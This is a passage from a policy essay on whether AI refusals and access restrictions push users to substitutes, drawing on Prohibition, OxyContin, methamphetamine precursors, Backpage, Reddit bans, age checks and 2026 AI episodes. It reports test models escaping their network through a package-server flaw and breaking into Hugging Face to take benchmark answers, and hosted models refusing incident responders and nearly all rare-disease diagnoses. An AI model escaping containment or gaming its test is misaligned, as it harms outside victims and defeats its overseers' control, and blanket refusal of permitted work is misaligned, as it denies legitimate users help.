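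**Catastrophic tails.** Because h is an average, it can be the same for a thousand small thefts and for a tiny chance of a disaster. Society can recover from the thefts but perhaps not from the disaster, and nobody can estimate very small probabilities well. On tobacco, the National Academies advise giving more weight to the error of accepting a product that doesn't reduce harm than to the error of rejecting one that does. This caution matters most for irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights.

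### The values each view assumes

Supporters of restriction assume that d and u are low and h is high. They don't need d to be 0, because fewer capable attackers still helps, as Anderljung and Hazell argue for toxin-design software. They also tend to doubt that m is high, and Clymer and colleagues give this doubt some support. Clymer and colleagues' approach assumes that an attacker needs many requests over days or weeks, which gives the developer time to respond, and they concede that it is difficult to apply when a few requests can cause serious harm.

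Supporters of vetted access assume that a is low, m is high, and legitimate users gain a lot that they can't get elsewhere, so L × b is large and c is low. They can accept moderate values of d and u. Their case is strongest for capabilities that have many defensive uses and limited damage per attack, and weakest for capabilities that would let one wrongly admitted person do enormous harm.

Advocates of open access assume that d and u are close to 1. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that AI can be misused but argues that controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes judging an open model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do, which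 corresponds to 1 − d × u. The paper found that many earlier studies did not provide sufficient evidence that open models increase marginal risk.

Open access means everyone gets in and nobody is monitored, so a is 1 and m is 0. With the original figures, where h is 1,000 and d × u is 0.3, the extra harm over refusal is 100 × 1,000 × 0.7 = 70,000. At the same b and c, open access would have to serve more than 70,000 legitimate users to offset that harm, compared with the 2,000 in the vetted program. If d × u is 0.81, it would have to serve more than 19,000. But substitutes that good would also help legitimate users, who would then gain less from the release. If c rises to 0.9, the number needed grows to 95,000.

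Open access could still be the best policy if it reached enough defenders to lower h for everyone, so its advocates need evidence about how much it helps defenders as well as about what attackers could use instead.

In a more detailed model, no policy is best under every set of assumptions either. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Widening the ranges raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%.

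### What evidence has to supply

Commey lists six quantities that a release decision needs and that remain unmeasured, including the time each group takes to find a substitute and the harm done by people who would act only if access were easy. For the simple model, the list is:

- **d:** the share of refused misusers who continue with a substitute.
- **u:** the harm they can do with it. A benchmark score is only a rough guide, because an attacker also needs hardware, skill and a target.
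- **a:** the share of misusers who get past vetting, including those who steal or buy a member's login.
- **m:** the share of admitted misusers whom monitoring stops for good, before they do harm.
- **N and h:** the number of would-be misusers and the expected harm from each, with the worst cases considered separately.
- **L and b:** the number of legitimate users admitted and the protection they put in place.
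- **c:** how much of that protection they could have achieved with other models, after allowing for cost, delay and legal limits.

If we had reliable values of d, u and m, we could tell which policy leads to less harm from misuse, even without knowing how many attackers there are. The overall choice also depends on h, which is hardest to estimate for attacks that have never happened.

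## What bans did to users of alcohol, drugs and online services

Studies of older bans provide data on some quantities that nobody has yet measured well for AI. Researchers have followed drinkers, drug users and website visitors through sudden restrictions and estimated how many gave up, what the others used instead and how dangerous the substitute was. Because most of these people wanted the product for themselves, the studies are more informative about d, the share of users who move to a substitute, and u, the substitute's harm relative to the original's, than about how determined attackers behave.

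### Drinking during Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933, the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcohol for drinking. Bootleggers did not report their sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated consumption from statistics on alcohol-related deaths, mental illness and crime. Consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-ban level, then rose to between 60% and 70% over the next several years, with the ban still in force.

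Drinking stayed about the same just after repeal and took years to return to its pre-ban level. If the ban had still been holding drinking down by a third in 1933, we might expect a jump when it ended. The lack of one may mean the ban had stopped making much difference by then. But habits may also change slowly, and many people in the Great Depression had little money for drink.

The estimates depend on imperfect substitutes for sales records, usually deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes. These deaths drop soon after people stop drinking, because the liver partly recovers, but take years to rise when people start again. Estimates based on cirrhosis can therefore date a rise in drinking later than it happened.

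The main dispute is over how much of the early fall the ban caused, and one of the original researchers came to doubt that it caused much. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Miron offered three possible reasons: drinkers may not have cared much about price, forbidding alcohol may have made it more attractive, or prices may not have risen much because illegal sellers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) used state-level death rates and found that bans by individual states had a minimal effect on cirrhosis. It also found that part of the national decline came before 1920, perhaps because of earlier federal measures against alcohol.

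So Americans clearly drank much less in the early 1920s, but it is uncertain how much of the drop the ban caused. The rebound is more useful for a debate about displacement, because it happened while the law stayed the same. A likely explanation is that illegal suppliers needed a few years to build their trade. If so, d measured in the first year of a ban will understate d in the fifth.

### OxyContin and heroin

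OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, releases its dose over 12 hours. People who wanted a high could get the whole dose at once by crushing the original pill and snorting or injecting it. On August 5, 2010, Purdue Pharma, the manufacturer, stopped shipping that pill without public notice, and four days later it began shipping a version that turned gummy when crushed. Patients who swallowed the pill whole still got pain relief, and the price did not change. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, this was a well-targeted restriction because it blocked the most dangerous misuse and left legitimate use almost untouched.

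Other policies changed at around the same time. Florida, for example, was closing its "pill mills", clinics that supplied opioids with few questions asked. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compared states instead of looking only at the national trend, since any effect of the new pill should have been largest where misuse was most common. Before the new pill was introduced, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island.

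OxyContin misuse fell by about 40% nationally, and it fell most, by nearly half, in the states where it had been most common. But heroin deaths also rose most in those states. Before 2010, a state's heroin death rate had almost no correlation with its rate of OxyContin misuse. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The national heroin death rate rose from 1.0 per 100,000 in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014, and Alpert and colleagues attribute as much as 80% of the increase through 2013 to the reformulated OxyContin.

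Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used the timing of the change instead. They tested each month or quarter from 2009 to 2011 to find when each trend most likely broke. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began climbing in September. None of seven other opioids showed a significant drop at that time, which makes a general change in doctors' prescribing an unlikely explanation.

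Neither paper found that the new pill reduced overdose deaths overall. Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the pill prevented, but their statistics show only that they could not rule out one-for-one replacement. Alpert and colleagues' estimates for total deaths are also too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Still, deaths did not visibly fall, as they should have if the restriction had cut misuse by 40% and people had simply stopped.

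This could happen without most users switching. Both papers cite a survey of people in drug treatment, in which about a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs after the change. About 70% of that third, or roughly 23% of everyone surveyed, had moved to heroin. Only 3% said they had given up drugs altogether. Others could still misuse the pill by swallowing more of it, and people shared ways to defeat the new coating online. Among recreational users of painkillers in general, fewer than 1% had ever tried heroin.

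A small share was enough because heroin kills more of its users. The product d × u can reach 1 even when d is low. For example, if a quarter of users move to a substitute four times as deadly, the restriction prevents no deaths. This part of the result probably does not apply to AI, where the substitute is usually weaker than the model that refused.

Some researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause. A 2016 review by Compton and colleagues pointed out that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths rose slightly from 2007, but reply that this cannot explain the sharp break in 2010. Their result also holds when they leave out Florida. The price of heroin was falling throughout, but Evans and colleagues calculate that a 1% fall in price would have had to raise deaths by more than 15% to account for the increase. They ended their main comparison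 of states before 2013 because the synthetic opioid fentanyl began to spread that year.

The switch also made drug use harder to track. The Drug Enforcement Administration records legal shipments of oxycodone by the milligram, but nobody keeps such records for heroin. Alpert and colleagues therefore could not tell whether many people had switched at moderate risk or a few had switched at high risk. Admissions to treatment for heroin rose about 30 times as much as deaths did, and they took this as a sign that many people had switched.

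### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

The OxyContin studies mainly measure how users responded, because Purdue's competitors were not free to sell the old pill. Evidence of how producers respond comes from restrictions on methamphetamine. In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of ephedrine, a chemical that methamphetamine producers relied on, as The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* explains. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracked the consequences in data from California.

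| Measure | Change after the disruption | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to the original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |

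Use of the drug among people arrested for any reason also fell, by 55%. Property crime and violent crime did not fall substantially, so reducing use of a drug does not necessarily reduce every harm people associate with it.

This is the best case for temporary disruption. Hospital admissions for the drug halved, and many people were better off for about a year and a half, so the restriction did not just move people to something worse. It worked because producers depended on ephedrine and its close relative pseudoephedrine. Making these chemicals takes a large and complex industrial process, so only a few companies do it, and a government can control a few companies. Controls on the chips that train and run AI models resemble this more closely than refusals by a model do.

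The recovery came from producers finding other ingredients. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how they moved to whatever each new law left out. A 1988 law regulated the chemicals as bulk powder but not in processed forms such as tablets. A 1993 law added restrictions on ephedrine tablets. A 1996 law tightened rules on sales of other medicines containing the chemicals but exempted blister packs, as did another law in 2000. Eventually many producers were buying ordinary cold medicine.

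Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states passed laws that limited how much of the cold medicine a customer could buy, and most required identification. Because the laws took effect on different dates, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states month by month. The number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state fell by 36%, and domestic production by an estimated 25%. But the price of methamphetamine did not rise, and the researchers found no change in arrests or in the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive for it. Imports from Mexico seem to have replaced the lost production.

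Those laws had some value, because home laboratories are dangerous and leave toxic waste. But they inconvenienced people with colds, and drug users went on much as before. The outcome probably differed from 1995 because a new supply was already available across a border. Dobkin and colleagues also think the 1995 shock is a poor guide to ordinary enforcement. It was probably among the largest and most abrupt cuts in a drug's supply in any developed country in 40 years. A smaller cut might affect mostly casual users, who do less harm.

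Some researchers are more optimistic about such controls. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews twelve studies in which James Cunningham and colleagues examined 26 regulations on drug ingredients in the United States, Canada and Mexico. They compared trends after each regulation with predictions based on earlier trends, and most of the studies also used a comparison series that the regulation should not have affected. They found higher prices, lower purity, fewer hospital admissions and less demand for treatment, for cocaine and heroin as well as methamphetamine.

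Giommoni considers these studies among the most substantial work in the field but is not fully persuaded, because they sometimes assume that a regulation took effect at a convenient moment, similar regulations had quite different results, and other events might explain some of the sudden changes. These objections matter most for the smaller effects. It is hard to think of a reason other than regulation for methamphetamine to lose more than three quarters of its purity within months in 1995.

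The controls have not kept methamphetamine scarce over three decades. *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine* (Caulkins, 2025) cites average purities of 91% among street dealers and 95% among high-level suppliers. A gram costs about $46, half the price of cocaine. Nobody knows what the market would look like without controls, but to make the effect of 1995 last, a government would have needed a new bottleneck every year or two.

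### Whether bans make products stronger

Critics of drug laws often claim that bans make drugs more potent, and some critics of AI restrictions have borrowed the idea. Richard Cowan, an economist who later led a marijuana legalization group, called this the iron law of prohibition. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) quotes his 1986 essay about crack: "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become."

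A smuggler's largest cost is avoiding detection, and bulky goods are harder to hide. A liter of spirits at 40% alcohol contains as much alcohol as eight liters of beer at 5%, so a spirits smuggler has only an eighth as much liquid to hide for each drink sold. A ban therefore raises the cost of beer more than the cost of whiskey.

Prices from the 1920s fit this well. Mark Thornton's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* (1991), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700%, brandy by 433% and spirits by 270%. The price of spirits relative to beer therefore fell by more than half, and Thornton argues that people drank more spirits than they had before the ban. The figures came from the economist Irving Fisher, who used them to argue that Prohibition was working. If they are right, they also count against Miron's suggestion that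 the ban barely raised prices.

In 2017, the public health experts Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis extended the argument to opioids. As officials restricted painkillers, users moved to heroin, and the market then moved to fentanyl, which is far more compact. One researcher told Undark that all the illegal fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 might have fitted into about ten industrial barrels.

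But potency also rises without a ban. Keith Humphreys, a professor of psychiatry at Stanford, points to stronger cannabis in states that have legalized it and to cigarette makers who enrich their tobacco with nicotine, and thinks the common cause is profit. OxyContin was a legal product, and its high dose made it attractive to misuse. Besides its size, fentanyl has other advantages for traffickers: it is cheap to make and its makers don't depend on poppy harvests, as Sarah Mars, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, notes.

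Enforcement can also make a drug weaker, as it did with methamphetamine in 1995. Sellers who run short can dilute what they have. Caulkins adds that much of the fentanyl now reaching the United States is in pills that are less than 2% fentanyl. If traffickers cared so much about bulk, they would carry the powder across the border and press the pills afterwards.

American sentencing rules reward dilution. According to Caulkins, it takes ten times as much of a weak methamphetamine mixture, by weight, to trigger the same federal sentence as methamphetamine that is at least 80% pure. Dealers could lower their risk by selling a weaker product, but almost none do. Legal penalties seem to have had little influence on purity in this market.

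"Iron law" is therefore too strong a name, and even Beletsky has said that it is not ironclad. More narrowly, a ban favors compact products when bulky ones are hard to hide and a compact version already exists. This pattern has no obvious counterpart in AI. Nobody has to smuggle a downloaded model across a border, and since stronger models usually need more hardware, a user who wants to avoid detection may have to settle for a weaker one.

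The unpredictability of illegal drugs may do more harm than their potency. The anthropologist Jennifer Carroll argues that people die because they cannot tell how much they are taking. Carroll and colleagues studied two years of records from Marion County, Indiana, and found that fatal overdoses rose near the site of an opioid seizure for the next three weeks. They suspect that customers who had lost a trusted dealer bought from a stranger. The drug supply varies widely. A federal laboratory that tested 496 drug samples in 2021 and 2022 found 174 different combinations of substances.

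### Backpage and the loss of a cooperative host

Online bans make it easier to study how a ban affects what investigators can see, because they often used the banned service's records. Backpage was an American classified advertising site that dominated the online market for commercial sex, and some of its advertisements offered trafficking victims. Federal authorities seized it in April 2018. Days later a new law, FOSTA, made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution and made it easier to sue sites that facilitated trafficking.

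The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the aftermath in *Sex Trafficking* (2021), using court cases, agency documents and interviews with officials. It found that the market had split among many sites. Some had moved abroad, and some had adopted payment methods that are harder to trace.

According to a 2019 FBI document cited by the GAO, the bureau had become significantly less able to identify and locate victims and traffickers. Agents had been familiar with Backpage, and the company had generally answered their legal requests. Foreign sites may ignore such requests, and getting help from another government can take months or years. By March 2021, prosecutors had brought only one case under FOSTA's new criminal provision, partly because they had already succeeded with older laws.

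The GAO's evidence that police lost visibility comes from the police themselves. The GAO did not measure whether trafficking rose or fell, and the closure may have prevented some by making customers harder to reach. While Backpage cooperated with police, it also earned money from the same advertisements that gave them leads. Still, the case shows that an authority can lose information by closing a service, even if the closure reduces the harm.

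### Reddit communities that moved

A group banned from a platform can set up its own site. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) compared the activity of two communities before and after they moved from the discussion site Reddit to their own websites. Reddit had banned r/Incels, a forum for men who resented their lack of sexual relationships, and had restricted and later banned r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump.

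The r/The_Donald and r/Incels communities both shrank after they moved off Reddit, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But the users who had moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalization in their language. Researchers did not find a similar overall increase among the users from r/Incels.

A ban that leaves a smaller and more extreme group can be either a success or a failure. Suppose that a forum has 80 casual members who each do 1 unit of harm and 20 committed members who each do 10, for a total of 280. After a ban, 20 casual and 15 committed members move to a new site, and each does as much harm as before. Total harm falls to 170, but harm per member rises from 2.8 to about 4.9 because most of the people who left were casual members.

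If the ban also angers the committed members so much that each does 20 units of harm, the total rises to 320 and the ban has backfired. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by measuring a forum's average hostility, so they need to follow the same people over time and learn what they do offline. Angry language is a weak measure of offline behavior, and two communities are too few to show how often a ban makes its targets worse.

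### Age checks on pornography sites

Louisiana began requiring pornography websites to verify their visitors' ages in January 2023, and many other states followed. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) examined what people then searched for on Google. The researchers compared each state that had a law with a weighted mix of states that didn't. They preregistered their plan and ran many reasonable versions of the analysis, so that the result would not depend on one convenient choice.

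Searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied with the laws, fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a visitor appear to be in another state, rose by 23.6%. Lang and colleagues think that the laws probably reduced the total somewhat, but that people adapted mainly by going to sites without age checks.

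Searches are an imperfect measure of visits, since regular users may go to a site without searching for it. The data also do not separate adults from minors. If most of the people who switched were adults avoiding an identity check, the laws could still have served their purpose by keeping some children away. A 14-year-old without a credit card may find it harder to get a VPN than an adult does, but both can use a free site that ignores the law.

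These laws restrict access by checking identity, so they resemble vetted access to AI more than a ban. Many of the people who left were legally entitled to stay and would have passed the check. Pornography viewers have stronger reasons to hide their names than a hospital's security worker does. But some security researchers also value their privacy, and a program that requires photo ID will probably lose some of them if a good substitute is free and requires no identification.

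### Close substitutes and distant ones

Comparing states in the OxyContin case gives the clearest test of how much the substitute matters. Evans and colleagues divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been high or low before 2010. In three of the groups, the combined death rate from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the new pill arrived, so the change may have saved lives there. In the states where both oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been high, the combined rate grew slightly faster. The restriction's effect seems to have depended on whether users had a heroin dealer nearby.

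Heroin had also become cheap and convenient. Adjusted for inflation, a gram of pure heroin cost under $500 in 2012, down from over $3,000 three decades earlier. In many suburbs, customers could order it by phone and have it delivered. Pornography viewers had an even closer substitute, which was free and took seconds to find. The Reddit communities had a more distant one, because they could copy a forum's software but not Reddit's audience, and their new sites attracted fewer newcomers. Methamphetamine producers had no ready replacement for ephedrine in 1995, which led to several months of scarcity.

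Most of these restrictions reduced use of the targeted product, at least for a time. The main exception was the cold medicine laws, which left users with a chemically identical substitute. How long the effects lasted depended on how quickly suppliers could adapt, and ranged from four months for methamphetamine prices to several years for alcohol use.

The restrictions also most affected suppliers that cooperated with the authorities. Purdue changed its pill, Backpage had answered legal requests, and Pornhub followed the age laws or withdrew from the states that passed them. Heroin dealers, foreign advertising sites and a pornography site that ignored the rules gained customers. Such restrictions can reduce total use and still move the remaining users to the suppliers least willing to make a product safer or disclose who is buying it.

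## Do refusals and bans move AI users to open models?

Refusals move some AI users to open-weight models. The clearest examples are security workers, because most hosted models refuse much of what they ask. People who lose access to a hosted model for other work seem mostly to switch to another hosted model. There is little direct evidence about cybercriminals, but the history of sexual deepfakes gives some idea of how people who misuse AI choose their tools.

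### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 11, 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's servers. The intruder uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands, collected credentials from the server that processed it, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses AI to separate real alerts from noise, detected the intrusion, and staff shut the intruder out two days after it began. Staff then had to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

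Hugging Face staff first sent the log, which was full of real attack commands and exploit code, to hosted models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines. They used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the company.

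Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried it out. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased prototype on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that require a model to write working attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the usual filters to measure their maximum capabilities. The test network's only outside link was a server that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, then broke in and took them.

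OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its vetted access program, but by that time the staff had already begun their investigation with GLM-5.2.

The Hugging Face case is the best evidence that a refusal can push a defender to an open-weight model. The staff tried hosted models, were refused and switched within a single investigation, so a lower price cannot explain the move. But few organizations could have switched so easily. Hugging Face works with open models every day and had the hardware to run a large one, while the hospital's security worker probably lacks both the experience and the hardware. Enrolling earlier in a vetted program might also have made the switch unnecessary. OpenAI's program had existed since February, but the models that refused were Anthropic's, and it is unclear whether either company's program would have allowed this log.

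Hugging Face wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a capable model tested and ready to run in-house before an attack. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, went further on social media and called for "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones" for all defenders. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports this call along with the view of Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst. He thought companies should replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation", which is close to what vetted access already does.

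SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders, much as Hugging Face does, to try hosted models on real attack data before an emergency and to keep an open-weight model as a backup. If many security teams do this, the next refusal will move them to open models more easily, because they will already have one running.

The incident is much weaker evidence about attackers, because no criminal chose a model. Hugging Face could not tell at first whether the intruder was using an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards defeated. The intruder turned out to be a set of hosted models whose developer had relaxed their safeguards for a test.

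### When another hosted model will answer

Hugging Face turned to open-weight models because the hosted models it tried refused the work. Such refusals are common in security, as the CyberDualEval results showed. In other fields, hosted models often differ in what they refuse, so a user can try another one.

In an extreme example from medicine, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested four hosted models on diagnosing 1,122 cases of rare disease. Fable 5 refused 99.4% of them. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none, and their first diagnosis was correct in 21% to 28% of cases. A doctor who got a refusal from Fable 5 could have used any of these three other hosted models, two of which are from the same company.

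A provider can also supply the substitute itself. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic can automatically pass it to a less capable Claude model, or the user can resend it by hand. The user gets a weaker answer but stays with a provider that can monitor the conversation. The biomedical tests reached Fable 5 through its API, and none of the 1,945 requests it refused across the paper's benchmarks were passed to another model. Developers who use the API have to set up their own fallback, and they may well choose another company's model.

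The simple model's *d* counts everyone who continues with a substitute, whichever one they use, even though the choice greatly affects visibility. Anthropic can still see what a person does after moving from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but nobody else can see what they do if they run GLM-5.2 at home.

### The suspension of Fable 5

A US export control order in June 2026 created a natural experiment on whether bans move users to open models. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The government eased the order for selected Mythos 5 users on June 26 and lifted it on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Users had no influence over these dates, so if their behavior changed when the suspension began and changed back when it ended, the suspension probably caused the change.

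*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. The experiment therefore shows what people do when they lose one very good model, not what they would do if every hosted model refused them.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. The data came from GitHub, where programmers propose changes to software and merge the ones they accept. Anthropic's programming tool can label each proposed change with the model that helped write it.

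| | Changes naming Fable 5 | All proposed changes per programmer per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before Fable 5's release | – | 4.8 |
| The three days of availability | 82.3% | – |
| During the suspension | 0.9% | 5.0 |
| After its return | 26.9% | 5.2 |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the labeled changes were attributed to Opus 4.8, the same company's next best model, and the programmers did not slow down.

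The labels don't show whether anyone left for an open-weight model, because the percentages cover only work with a Claude label. During the suspension, 6.7% of all the changes these programmers proposed had such a label, the same share as before Fable 5 came out. That is some evidence that programmers didn't leave Claude in large numbers. But the other 93% of their work could have been done with any model or none.

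Only about a quarter of the labeled changes named Fable 5 after its return, but there are simpler explanations than the suspension driving people away for good. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with stricter safeguards, and subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining about both. A new Claude Sonnet model had also come out the day before Fable 5 returned. A third of the group's labeled changes in this period named no model, mostly because one programmer used a custom label.

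Hua mainly wanted to know whether the better model helped people finish more work, which bears on *u*, the substitute's relative power. Opus 4.8 scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test, but access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The weaker model seems to have been nearly as useful for everyday programming.

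The measure is blunt because the programmers merged 95% of the sampled changes themselves and accepted almost everything. It also does not extend to difficult attacks. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6.2 Astra always did. A substitute one step behind can be almost as good for routine work but useless for the hardest tasks.

### OpenRouter before, during and after

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed AI models. It publishes how many tokens (pieces of words) each model handles, and these counts can show moves between companies, which Hua's labels cannot. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* used these figures to argue that GLM took Anthropic's customers during the suspension. The last column, calculated from the post's figures, is the relative change in each company's share between the second week and the fourth.

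| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 (release and suspension) | June 16–22 | June 23–29 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −15% |
| Zhipu AI (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | Not calculable |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | −10% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | −28% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | −20% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −16% |
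| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +6% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +55% |

The table is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears. Anthropic lost 3.1 points while GLM gained 6.7, but MiniMax, Tencent and Google lost larger fractions of their shares, and nobody had suspended their models. GLM was taking business from most of the market. Anthropic's loss also looks large only when compared with the week it launched Fable 5. Anthropic handled 5.63 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from roughly 4.6 trillion in the first.

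The daily rise in GLM use fits the arrival of GLM-5.2 better than the suspension. In early June, GLM models handled about 63 billion tokens a day, which is nearly 2% of the traffic, so the zeros in the table are too low. On the three days after the suspension, one of them a Monday, they handled 42, 36 and 50 billion. Use then jumped to 262 billion on June 16, when GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter, and to 600 billion the next day, when Zhipu AI published the weights. It later settled at around 330 billion.

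If the suspension had been the main cause, GLM use should have started rising at once. But some customers may have needed a few days to pick a replacement, and four days is too short a gap to fully separate the two events. Zhipu AI also used the suspension to promote its model. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the company announced that it believed in "a different path" at a time when frontier models can suddenly disappear.

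Chinese models, most of them open-weight, had already been gaining for months. Gordon reports that they held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of the suspension. According to Quartz (2026), American companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Minevich (2026) notes in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* that the share reached 58% in mid-July. Fable 5 had been back for about two weeks by then, so its absence cannot explain the record.

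Price is the usual explanation for the move to open models. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. Minevich, a technology investor, thinks American companies choose Chinese models because the savings are impossible to ignore.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared many models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model at a tenth of the price would attract only 12% to 16% more use. But better models tend to cost more, so this comparison probably understates how much customers respond to price when two models can do the same job. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research in which the market share of open models varied with both their relative price and their relative capability. GLM-5.2 was both cheap and capable. It ranked second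 only to Opus 4.8 on three benchmarks of long coding tasks, according to *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*.

Open models can also grow without people leaving closed ones. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, weekly use of the leading American laboratories' closed models on OpenRouter rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Use of open models grew faster.

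OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most people, since the service makes switching easy. Other businesses have moved more slowly. Ramp, which processes business spending, found that 6.1% of its customers that spend on AI paid for platforms serving open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune (2026)). Some of the users Anthropic lost may have gone to OpenAI rather than to open models. The programmer Simon Willison thought in July that OpenAI was "winning users simply due to the uncertainty that surrounds Fable access" (Willison (2026)).

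The June data show no clear evidence that the suspension moved users to open-weight models, though GLM-5.2's release could easily have hidden a small effect. The suspension was also a mild test, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it.

### Open weights on someone else's servers

Every GLM token in the OpenRouter figures passed through OpenRouter and then through a company that hosts the model. Either could keep records, ban a customer or answer a police request. A customer who moves from Claude to hosted GLM therefore escapes Anthropic's safeguards but not necessarily all monitoring. Hugging Face ran its investigation on its own machines, so data like OpenRouter's doesn't include it.

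Hosting companies have less control than a closed model's developer, because many of them may offer the same weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats choosing a host as a separate decision from choosing a model, since speed, cost and reliability differ between companies that serve the same one. A user whom one host cuts off can look for another that checks its users less closely. Even so, a host that keeps logs gives investigators more evidence than a private copy does.

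Market data therefore miss the displacement that should worry authorities most, the move to a private machine. They also do not show why people move. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people interested in running open models themselves, found little earlier research on why users adopt them. Besides refusals, plausible reasons include privacy, cost and curiosity. A survey would help to separate these reasons by asking new users of open models what they had tried before and why they stopped.

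### Votes against refusals

Two studies use votes from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, to measure how much people dislike refusals. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two AI models side by side and picks the better one or declares a tie.

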